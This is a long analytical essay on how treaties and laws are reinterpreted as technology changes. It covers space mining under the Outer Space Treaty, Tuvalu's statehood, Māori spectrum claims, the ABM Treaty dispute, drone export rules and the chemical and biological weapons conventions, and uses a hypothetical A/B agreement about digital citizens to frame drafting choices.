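Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The equatorial countries therefore had to argue that the orbit was not in outer space. The article also prevents any country from owning the Moon, but lawyers disagree about whether a company can own the ice it mines there.

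Supporters of mining point out that the treaty also leaves every country free to use outer space, and that using ice to make fuel means consuming it. Fishing crews own what they catch on the high seas, although no country owns the sea. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon, and other governments treated this as normal. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) adds that a later treaty, the Moon Agreement, bans appropriation only of resources "in place". That is weak evidence about Article II, because few countries have joined the agreement.

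Opponents answer that Article II expressly covers appropriation by use. They also argue that a government that grants its citizens ownership of lunar ice is exercising authority over the place the ice came from. A few hundred kilograms of rock collected for scientists are a weak precedent for an industry. The comparison with fishing also fails for a small asteroid. Fishing leaves the sea in place, but a company could mine an asteroid until nothing was left, making it hard to distinguish taking the resources from taking the territory.

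In 2015, the US Congress sided with the miners by giving American citizens the right to own and sell resources they obtain in space. The law also said that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Durrani discusses conflicting interpretations of the phrase "space resources obtained". The interpretation matters because a company might claim a deposit as soon as it finds one. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel thinks the law's content was less important than what it showed about how space law is made and who makes it.

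The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, take the similar position that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*), but the Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties. Under the Vienna rules, later practice has to show that the parties agree on an interpretation, which the accords alone can't do.

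Specialists disagree about how controversial the legality of space mining still is. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* calls it highly controversial among states and experts. IISL's *Space Resources* supports an international proposal that allows extraction as long as it respects Article II, and considers the proposal a fair balance. That condition doesn't settle much, because the dispute is about what respecting Article II requires.

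A UN working group is trying to write principles that every side can accept. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) repeated much of Article II's wording in the main text, but put the sentence allowing extraction in a separate part for proposals on which the group had no common understanding. The same part included a proposal for temporary safety zones around mining sites. Such zones could bring back the power to exclude others without any claim to territory. If a company needed thirty years to mine a deposit and kept rivals away throughout, its zone would work much like a border, even if the company owned only the ice it had already dug up.

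The draft also contained optional wording that would exclude satellite orbits and radio frequencies from the definition of "space resources". If states adopted it, the principles would not cover the resource the equatorial countries had claimed.

Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the group published a consolidated draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before its parent body's session in April 2027. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Freeland, had told delegates that the aim was consensus by 2027. Under the plan described in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the UN General Assembly might then adopt the principles. They would still not be binding, and states could accept a sentence about what extraction "inherently" is while still disagreeing about every actual mine.

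### A country that may lose its land

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of nine low islands and about 11,000 people, may lose its land to the rising sea. By the traditional legal definition, a state has a defined territory, a permanent population, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. In 2023 Tuvalu adopted a constitution under which the state will continue forever, even if climate change destroys its physical territory. The constitution also makes the country's maritime boundaries permanent.

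A country's constitution can't bind other countries, but the International Court of Justice gave Tuvalu some support in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court reasoned that once a state exists, losing one of its elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". It also concluded that the law of the sea does not require countries to redraw their established maritime boundaries when the coastline changes.

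The Court said "necessarily" without explaining what a state without land would have to keep to remain a state. Its point about boundaries has clearer practical value. Tuvalu has only about 26 square kilometres of land, but it controls fishing across hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of ocean and earns much of its income from fishing licences. It could keep selling these licences, and voting at the United Nations, after its islands became uninhabitable.

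Tuvalu's people would still need somewhere to live. Australia has recognised Tuvalu's continuing statehood in a treaty and offers up to 280 Tuvaluans a year the right to settle there. More than four fifths of the population entered the first ballot for these places, in 2025. Tuvalu has also begun making a detailed digital copy of its islands. The copy may preserve a record of the islands and help the government work from abroad, but people cannot live in it. The position would be different for people who already run on computers, such as the ten thousand copies in B's share. Their home would be the computers that run them, so whether they kept it need not depend on what happened to a planet.

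### Radio waves under a treaty of 1840

The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, promises the chiefs continued authority over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things). Nobody then knew that radio waves existed. When New Zealand created tradable rights to radio frequencies in 1989, Māori claimants objected that the government was about to sell something the Treaty protected.

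The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty, had recognised the Māori language as taonga in 1986. The claimants argued, among other things, that if the Crown had a duty to protect the language, it had to ensure the language had a place in broadcasting. In 1990 the Tribunal recommended making frequencies available for Māori broadcasting.

Claimants also argued that the spectrum itself was taonga. They said that Māori had used part of it long before anyone built a radio, for example when they navigated by starlight, and that the Treaty entitled them to share in the development of what they had. The Crown replied that nobody had used radio frequencies in 1840 and that modern technology had given them their value. In 1999, shortly before an auction of mobile phone frequencies, a majority of the Tribunal found that Māori were entitled to a fair and equitable share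 of the spectrum. Judge Patrick Savage dissented because he did not think the Treaty gave Māori special rights in a resource that was unknown when they signed it.

Starlight and radio waves are the same kind of radiation at different frequencies, which gives the claimants some support. But people can treasure starlight without having a claim to transmit, so this doesn't settle the matter. The argument from language is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew about radiation in 1840. The Crown had promised to protect the language, and broadcasting had become one of the main ways of keeping a language alive.

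The Tribunal can usually only make recommendations, and the government went ahead with the auction. But it let a Māori trust buy one block of frequencies at a discount and gave the trust NZ$5 million, which helped create a new mobile network, 2degrees, in 2009. In 2022 the government agreed to allocate Māori a fifth of future national commercial spectrum. The two sides could divide the use of the spectrum without first agreeing on who had owned it in 1840.

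### Servers abroad, digital property and computers in orbit

Estonia runs much of its government online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential databases on its own servers in a data centre in Luxembourg, known as a *data embassy*. The two governments wrote a special agreement because the ordinary rules on embassies were meant for diplomats, not servers. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, but the ground still belongs to Luxembourg. Estonia therefore has a power to exclude outsiders that normally comes with territory, though its servers depend on electricity and cables in Luxembourg.

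English lawyers traditionally divided personal property into things people can physically possess, such as a bicycle, and rights they can enforce in court, such as a debt. A bitcoin doesn't fit either category, because nobody can hold it and nobody owes it to its owner. The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. Parliament left judges to decide which digital things qualify.

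The Act matters less for rented computing power, which already fits the old categories. A company that buys a server owns a physical thing, while one that pays for a thousand hours on someone else's server has a contract and may recover only part of its money if the provider goes bankrupt. Neither arrangement determines who controls the program running on the server. An engineer with the right password might direct the program from another continent without owning the server or paying for its use.

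A computer in orbit can be under a country's jurisdiction without being in any country's territory. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor made for data centres. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. This works well for a single satellite but less well for a program that moves every few minutes between satellites registered in three countries, because the rule applies to the machines, not to the computation.

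### Whether A's program has entered B's territory

A ran its program in B's star systems on computers rented from B's citizens, so it did not need to own anything there. The citizens could let A use their machines, but only B could waive the protection of its border, just as a homeowner who invites a foreign guest to stay can't exempt the guest from immigration law. A therefore couldn't settle the dispute by arguing that it had not trespassed because the citizens invited it.

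What A gains also depends on whether it owns machines, controls a program or holds a claim to computing capacity. Suppose B's computers can do 1,000 units of work a day, and the digital citizens who live on them need 300 to think at normal speed. If A leases 800 units and leaves them idle, only 200 remain, so B's citizens can think at only two thirds of normal speed, even though A owns no machine there and runs no program.

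The enforcer could look at which territorial powers B has lost, just as the Supreme Court looked at what the Causbys could no longer do with their farm. This *functional* reading is close to reading the clause by its purpose, but the two can differ. An enforcer that follows the purpose needs evidence of why the signatories wanted a border, while one that follows the functional reading needs to know what control of a territory does for B now. The table compares these readings with the original meaning, where "enter" is assumed to have meant physically crossing the border, and the border's purpose is assumed to have been to keep A's power out of B's affairs.

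| What A does in B's star systems | Original meaning | Purpose | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a few computers for its accounts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buys computers there and obeys B's laws | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Leases most of the capacity and leaves it idle | Allowed | Unclear, since A gives no orders | Forbidden if B's people lose their use of it |
| Runs the power supply and ignores B's courts | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

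The original meaning gives the most predictable answers, but it can be too strict as well as too lenient. If "enter" already covered computer systems at signing, even A's accounting program might break the agreement, although it doesn't harm B.

The functional reading fits these cases better, but it could expand without limit. A's exports might put some of B's factories out of business, and A's films might change how B's citizens vote. Both reduce B's control over its own affairs, but few people would call either an entry. The Supreme Court faced a similar risk because all aircraft cause some disturbance, so it required interference with the land to be direct and immediate. An enforcer that used this test could rule against a program that shuts off B's electricity but not against a popular film.

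The enforcer could also check whether B can still stop the program. If B's courts order the owners of the computers to shut it down and A complies, B still governs its territory and can protect itself with ordinary laws, such as a cap on how much computing capacity foreigners may lease. If the program copies itself elsewhere to escape the order, B has lost the power to keep A out. Sometimes B will have the power to stop the program but be unable to use it, for instance because its hospitals would lose electricity. B's control would then be mostly nominal, and the enforcer should give it little weight.

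The enforcer need not remove the program even if it finds that A has entered. The Causbys were entitled to payment for the use of their air, but the Court did not ground the planes. The enforcer could likewise let the program run if A pays for what B has lost. To avoid the lower court's mistake, it should then specify how much capacity A may use, which systems A may control and for how long. Payment would be a poor remedy if A controlled the power supply, though, because B negotiated for a border and never agreed to sell it.

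## Reclassification and loopholes in arms control treaties

Arms control treaties rarely have an enforcer as neutral as a court deciding how much airspace a farmer owns. Governments mostly judge for themselves whether their weapons comply, so these treaties are good evidence of how interpreters behave when they have something to gain. The usual temptation is *reclassification*, which means moving an object into another category of an agreement without changing the object. This can be a sensible response to new technology or a way of escaping a promise.

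### A treaty that provided for unknown physics

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country deterred nuclear attack by being able to retaliate, and a good enough defence on the other side could have taken that ability away. The treaty therefore prohibited defences covering a whole country. It allowed each side two small fixed sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.

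Three provisions later caused trouble. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, reprints the two articles, and the third provision is in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972):

- **Article II** defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
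- **Article V** forbids each side to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.
- **Agreed Statement D** deals with future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such systems, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative and came to include plans for weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) reports that this surprised even Secretary of State George Shultz. Eight days later Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but promised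 that the programme would keep to the old one.

Both sides in the debate thought that the treaty allowed laboratory research and tests of fixed, land-based lasers at agreed ranges, and that it prohibited deploying lasers without further agreement. They disagreed about whether a country could develop and test such weapons in space.

### Sofaer's broad reading

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II defines an ABM system partly by its components. On his reading, the term covers only systems made of the kinds of parts that existed in 1972, so Article V does not ban testing a laser in space. He held that only Agreed Statement D applies to lasers, and it restricts deployment without mentioning development or testing.

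Sofaer's best argument was that the traditional reading makes Agreed Statement D redundant. Article III prohibits all ABM deployments except certain missiles, launchers and radars at the permitted sites. If lasers count as ABM systems, Article III already bans their deployment, and the negotiators did not need a separate statement.

Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made further arguments in findings that McConnell (1987) put into the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. They argued that Article V also restricts launchers that can reload quickly but does not mention lasers that could fire continuously, which would be an odd omission if the article covered lasers. They also pointed out that the Soviet delegation had wanted to define ABM systems by their components. According to the findings, the delegation accepted the words "currently consisting of"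 only after the Americans promised to settle the question of future systems elsewhere in the treaty.

The staff added that interpreters should not read an unclear treaty as limiting a state's right to defend itself. This resembles the default rule some originalists favour for unclear texts.

### Senator Nunn's reply

Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered Sofaer in a series of speeches in 1987. He argued that the negotiators had put the word "currently" into Article II so that the definition would not be limited to the components of 1972. Harbour adds that Agreed Statement D refers to future devices as "ABM systems", which makes no sense if only devices with 1972 components can be ABM systems. Raymond Garthoff, one of the American negotiators, responded to Sofaer's point about redundancy that the treaty contains other redundancies and that no rule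 forbids them.

Nunn also relied on the negotiating record. In August 1971 the American delegation received instructions to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying any mobile system, including futuristic ones. Its draft of what became Article V mentioned "other devices" that could do the work of missiles, launchers and radars. In September the Soviet side proposed shorter wording without that phrase. Its negotiator, Victor Karpov, said the new wording made the phrase unnecessary and agreed that the new wording covered "any type of present or future components". Nunn stressed that Karpov was the senior Soviet official on the matter and was speaking at a formal session held to conclude the deal.

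Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and later worked for Reagan, did not think this settled the matter. In early 1987 he discussed it with John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, in a meeting summarised in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nitze thought that by "future" Karpov might have meant only future devices that used the old technology, while Rhinelander remembered an agreement that covered new technology too. Rhinelander's version is more plausible, since Karpov was explaining why the Americans could drop a phrase they had written to cover new technology. But after Karpov's explanation, the Soviet delegation continued to object that autumn to limits on undefined future systems. Harbour thinks the delegation was worried about fixed systems, on which the two sides had not yet agreed.

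The parties' later practice also supports Nunn. He found that Sofaer had identified no official American statement before October 1985 that allowed tests of such weapons in space. From 1979, the government's annual reports to Congress had indicated that such tests were banned, and the 1984 report applied the ban to "directed energy technology". In 1983 a Soviet general responsible for arms control said in an interview that Article V banned lasers. Neither country had tested such a weapon in space, but this is weak evidence because neither had the technology.

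Overall, Nunn had the better case on the text, the negotiations and later practice. Sofaer's redundancy argument is good, but it may show only that the drafting was untidy. Congress refused to fund tests that broke the traditional reading, and the Reagan administration never carried one out. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading.

### Why foresight did not prevent the quarrel

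The negotiators expected new physics and wrote a provision for it, as drafters of long agreements are often told to do, but within 13 years the two countries were arguing about what the provision meant.

The negotiators had reasons not to be clearer. The American delegation had instructions to leave room for testing fixed lasers without drawing attention to the loophole. According to Harbour, each side was also trying to learn about the other's laser research while hiding its own. Discussing examples openly would have made the record clearer but revealed what each country was working on. Signatories of any agreement about future technology may have the same motive to be vague.

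The negotiators also didn't foresee every relevant technology. "No one thought of mirrors in space then", Nitze told Rhinelander. A mirror in orbit could redirect a beam from a laser on the ground, which would raise the question of whether the mirror was a component of an ABM system. Agreed Statement D also postponed the hardest decisions until the weapons existed, when each government would know which answer suited it.

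Appealing to the original meaning did not end the dispute, because both sides claimed to follow it, but it gave Nunn a record against which to test Sofaer's claims. Arguments from the treaty's purpose were looser. De Tar thinks it would make little sense for a treaty against nationwide defences to allow tests of every defence that used new components. A defender of Sofaer could reply that the ban on deployment still served that purpose. But a country that had finished its tests could deploy a defence quickly if it left the treaty, so the ban on testing gave the other side useful warning.

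### Drawing the line with numbers

The treaty limited defences against *strategic* missiles, the kind the two countries aimed at each other. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, provided neither country gave those defences the ability to stop strategic ones. But it did not define "strategic". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that an accompanying agreement had covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s some missiles built for regional wars could fly much further than that, so a defence against them might break the treaty.

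In the early 1990s, the United States proposed that a defence should count as an ABM system only if it had *demonstrated* that it could stop a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia objected that a defence might be able to stop Russian missiles even if nobody had ever tested it against such a target. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors.

In September 1997 the United States and Russia agreed not to test defences against shorter-range missiles on targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had ranges above 3,500 kilometres. A defence that kept to these limits was outside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if its interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres per second. The two countries could not agree on whether faster interceptors complied with the treaty, so they banned them from space and otherwise left each country to judge whether its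 own complied.

The 1997 agreements never took effect. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, and the United States left in June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. Withdrawing was more honest than stretching the treaty's words, because Russia knew exactly which promise had ended and could respond. If A and B cannot leave their agreement, a party that comes to hate one of its terms can escape that term only by reinterpreting it.

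### When a drone counts as an aircraft

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when seven countries agreed to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers missiles for chemical and biological weapons. It is voluntary, and each government applies the shared guidelines through its own laws. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* notes that the regime has no verification or enforcement requirements.

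The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these, and may approve them only on rare occasions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States began asking the other members in 2017 to relax the rules for some drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that the United States acted alone after two years of talks without agreement. From July 2020 it treated Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted Category II, which removed the presumption against exporting them although the drones had not changed.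 In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), a senior State Department official defended this as a responsible way of applying the presumption.

In January 2025 President Biden gave officials more flexibility to approve exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to certain partners with strong export controls. The policy still excluded complete production facilities, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). In September 2025 the Trump administration went further, announcing that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this change could allow the sale of more than 100 large drones to Saudi Arabia.

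Supporters argue that the old classification was a mistake. Horowitz (2017) pointed out that a modern drone, like an aircraft and unlike a missile, returns to base after its mission. He thought that if the regime claimed to control drones but plainly failed to, it would lose credibility on missiles too. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), the missile defence analyst Tom Karako says that drones "are aircraft" and that the regime was designed for the Cold War, when its main concern was missiles reaching Soviet client states. His colleague Kari Bingen observes that China, Turkey and Iran now lead the market for armed drones. On this view, American restraint does not stop buyers from getting drones, because they turn to other suppliers.

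These are good reasons to change the rule but weaker reasons to reinterpret it. The guidelines exempt "manned aircraft" and cover drones by name, so the members had drones in mind when they chose, perhaps badly, to draw the line at whether a pilot is on board.

Critics worry mainly that others will reuse the argument. Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, warns that other governments could claim the same discretion and sell missile technology to America's adversaries. The Congressional Research Service also quotes his 2018 warning that relaxing the rules for drones could justify relaxing them for missiles with conventional warheads. That worry was reasonable, since Karako now says that missiles "just aren't that special" either, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform. CENJOWS's *The US Reinterpretation of the Missile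 Technology Control Regime*, an Indian analysis, warns that the regime could fragment.

The danger posed by the drones themselves is less clear. Experts have long feared that buyers could turn them into cruise missiles, but the Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports played down this risk. Some restrictions would remain in any case, since governments also control exports of fighter aircraft. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* supports the new reading but calls for updated standards and strong safeguards alongside it.

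Governments continued to revise their own export controls in 2026. In August the United States eased a separate set of national controls on drones with civilian and military uses. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reports that it raised one flight-time threshold from 30 minutes to three hours, while tightening controls on exports to some sanctioned countries. In October China announced adjusted licensing rules for certain drones, engines and autopilots, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). China cited its non-proliferation obligations. It is not a member of the regime, but it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

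### Cruisers, incomplete orbits and heavy missiles

The 1936 Montreux Convention governs the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It lets Black Sea countries send large warships through, but its definition of these "capital ships" leaves out aircraft carriers. In 1976 the Soviet Union wanted to send a new ship, the *Kiev*, out of the Black Sea. The *Kiev* had a flight deck and carried aircraft, but the Soviet Union called it a cruiser. Turkey, which controls the straits, let it pass.

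The label was convenient, but it had some basis in the text. The convention defines a carrier as a ship designed or adapted *primarily* to operate aircraft at sea, and a flight deck alone does not make a ship a carrier. The *Kiev* also carried powerful missiles, so the Soviet Union could say that aircraft were not the ship's main purpose. Any definition based on purpose, including those in the bans on chemical and biological weapons, gives a builder some room to describe the purpose of what it builds favourably. Turkey was not a neutral judge, because a confrontation with Moscow might have put at risk the valuable control over the straits that the convention gave it.

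The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. A few weeks later the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a weapon that would enter a low orbit. He said that this would not break the treaty, because the weapon would come down before completing an orbit. That is a narrow reading, since an object can be in orbit before it has gone all the way around. In 1979 the two countries signed the SALT II treaty, which banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name. SALT II never formally took effect, but the Soviet Union removed the weapons in the early 1980s.

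When a treaty leaves a term undefined, one party has sometimes also tried to define it alone. A 1972 agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union refused to define "heavy". Koplow (1989) recounts in *Constitutional Bait and Switch* that the United States issued its own definition and told Congress it was a safeguard. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was larger than any earlier light missile and smaller than its earlier heavy one. American officials eventually conceded that the deployment did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted their definition.

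### Telling adaptation from evasion

Acceptance by the other parties is the best sign that a new reading is a fair adaptation. The United States and Russia openly agreed on a new reading in 1997. In 1985 the Soviet Union objected to the broad reading, and Harbour thinks the reading could have become legally acceptable if the Soviet Union had stayed silent.

Assent is an imperfect test. McNamara accepted the Soviet weapon, but he could not do so on behalf of the other parties to the Outer Space Treaty. A party that benefits from an outdated rule may also refuse any change, however reasonable. Horowitz may be right about drones even though the other members did not agree. But in that case the United States could have said openly that it was departing from part of a voluntary arrangement, instead of presenting the departure as compliance.

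It also helps to ask who gains from a new reading, but its timing is more revealing, since nearly everyone who proposes a reading gains something from it. The broad reading of the ABM Treaty appeared only after the United States had a programme that might need it. Koplow suggests asking whether a new reading creates obligations or releases a party from them. A reading that only releases the party proposing it deserves more suspicion than one that also requires that party to give something up. In 1997, for example, the United States gained freedom for its slower interceptors but accepted a ban on basing the faster ones in space.

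A third test is whether the interpreter would accept the same reading from a rival. If the Soviet Union had announced in 1984 that it could test lasers in space, American officials could have quoted their own report to Congress against it. American supporters of drone sales would probably object if China justified selling large drones to Iran by calling them aircraft. They can reasonably reply that selling to an ally is different, but every government thinks its own allies are safe, so a rule with that exception would restrain very few sales.

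The test is too easy to pass for a party that is far ahead. A country with the best lasers might sincerely let everyone test them in space, knowing that nobody else could. So it should also have to imagine being behind.

An independent enforcer could apply these tests to A and B, but it would need to adjust the last one. Suppose B renames its machine workers' distress reports "maintenance alerts" without changing the machines. The enforcer has to ask whether B would accept the new label if B had given up star systems for the ban on suffering. It can't ask whether B would accept the relabeling from A, because the ban binds only B. The border clause binds both parties, so the enforcer can ask whether each would accept the same conduct from the other. If A would object to a program from B running A's power supply, A can't call its own program in B's territory ordinary trade.

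## Drafting terms that survive conceptual change

A and B might have avoided some of their disputes by writing a better agreement. No drafter can list every future machine, so each drafting technique relies on something else staying the same while the world changes.

| Technique | Example | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| List the banned things | A schedule of dangerous chemicals | The ways of doing harm |
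| Ban a purpose | A ban on any chemical meant for poisoning people | People's aims, and other people's ability to recognise them |
| Contract on results | A promise to pay A for whatever a new device costs it | What the parties value |
| Tie the term to a measurement | The kilogram | The laws of physics |
| Attach examples | Illustrations in a criminal code | Readers' sense of which cases are alike |
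| Name an interpreter | A court | The institution and the parties' trust in it |
| Add a fallback | A rule for charitable gifts whose purpose has failed | Agreement about what the term was for |

### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, when genetic engineering had barely begun. Its first article bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities "have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This is a *general-purpose criterion*, a ban defined by intended use instead of a list of banned items. The ABM Treaty's phrase "other physical principles", from the same year, was a less successful attempt to provide for future weapons.

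The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same technique. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. A factory may keep tonnes of a poisonous chemical to make plastics, but the chemical becomes a weapon if the owner means to poison people with it.

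Companies can now make DNA to order from a digital file, which nobody could do in 1972. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that the convention covers synthetic DNA intended for a weapon. They rely on the convention's words about origin and method of production, the preamble's aim to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons, and the parties' declaration that the first article applies to all scientific developments in the life sciences. They add an argument from evolutionary interpretation, but they hardly need it, because a text that covers every method of production includes methods invented after it was written.

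More worryingly, they found gaps in the lists that governments use to carry out the ban. Every country they knew to have DNA synthesis companies controls exports of some genetic material. But many countries' domestic lists name only whole organisms, so a company may face controls on exporting a piece of DNA but not on selling it at home.

### The chemical lists and Novichok

Inspectors can't investigate the purpose of every chemical in every laboratory, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. Schedule 1, the strictest, is mainly for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. The schedules guide verification, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

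The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, show how the ban and the lists work together. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) reports that Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them because they feared exposing their sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. The schedules therefore began with a gap that some negotiating governments knew about.

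In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. The attack broke the Chemical Weapons Convention even though the nerve agent was on none of its lists, because the general-purpose criterion covered it. But since it was unlisted, governments had no duty to declare it, and inspectors had no routine way to look for it.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia objected and made its own proposal, then dropped the part that other members would not accept. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus, the first changes to the schedules. The changes took effect in June 2020.

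That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, concludes that no list will ever be complete. Navalny later died in prison, of natural causes according to Russia. In the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by Britain's FCDO, the five governments concluded that a toxin had very probably killed him, and accused Russia of breaking both conventions. Their accusation does not depend on the schedules, which name only two toxins, neither of them the one in this case.

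### What a ban on purposes misses

A government can nearly always think of a peaceful reason for what it is doing. Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, points out that the Biological Weapons Convention bans only what has "no justification", so a state can argue that it has some justification, however minor. The convention's words about types and quantities partly close this loophole. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes similar words in that convention as an objective test that protects against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a state would struggle to explain a thousand tonnes of nerve agent by saying that it is testing gas masks.

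Even well-drafted terms need someone to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations to create one failed in 2001 (Hart and Trapp, *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, 2011). The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but its members rarely use their strongest powers. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, states have hesitated to demand challenge inspections when they suspect that someone has used a chemical weapon. After Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, and Kelle writes that it replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. Better wording in the convention would not have helped, because nobody claimed that it permits assassination.

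Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, raises a problem of wording. For most of its existence, a modern biological weapon may be only a set of data, design tools and orders to laboratories in several countries, and it is hard to say when this stops being research. The convention partly addresses this, because it bans developing an agent as well as possessing one and forbids states to help other states acquire one. A government that knowingly gave another a weapon design would probably break the second rule, even if it handed over no organism. It is less clear what the convention requires when a company makes a powerful design tool public.

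A purpose test would do little for the ban on suffering, because B builds its machines to work and any suffering is a side effect. A ban on machines *intended* to suffer would not shut down any factory.

### Deciding now or deciding later

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the choice between precise and general wording as a choice about when to decide a law's content. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act. A *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court judges what a driver did. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work each time someone applies them.

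Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit to apply in each case, while a standard takes 10 to write and 3 to apply. The standard takes less work in total for fewer than 45 cases, and the rule takes less for more than 45. This is a good reason to have both layers in the chemical convention. Factories handle the same chemicals every day, so lists are worth the work of writing them, but a new way of poisoning people may appear only once in a decade, so a standard suits it better.

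Kaplow's comparison assumes that lawmakers could write the rule if they spent enough. Drafters who lack the concept of a machine worker can't write a rule about one however much they spend, so they have to use a standard for such cases. The enforcer's first decision can then serve as a rule for later cases. But B would learn whether its factories were legal only after building them, unless the enforcer gave rulings in advance.

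### Contracting on results

Economists often explain gaps in contracts by the difficulty of describing, or even imagining, every future situation. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this difficulty need not matter. If the parties can estimate the chances of their future payoffs, meaning how much each may gain or lose, they can do as well as if they had been able to describe the physical circumstances too. They write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

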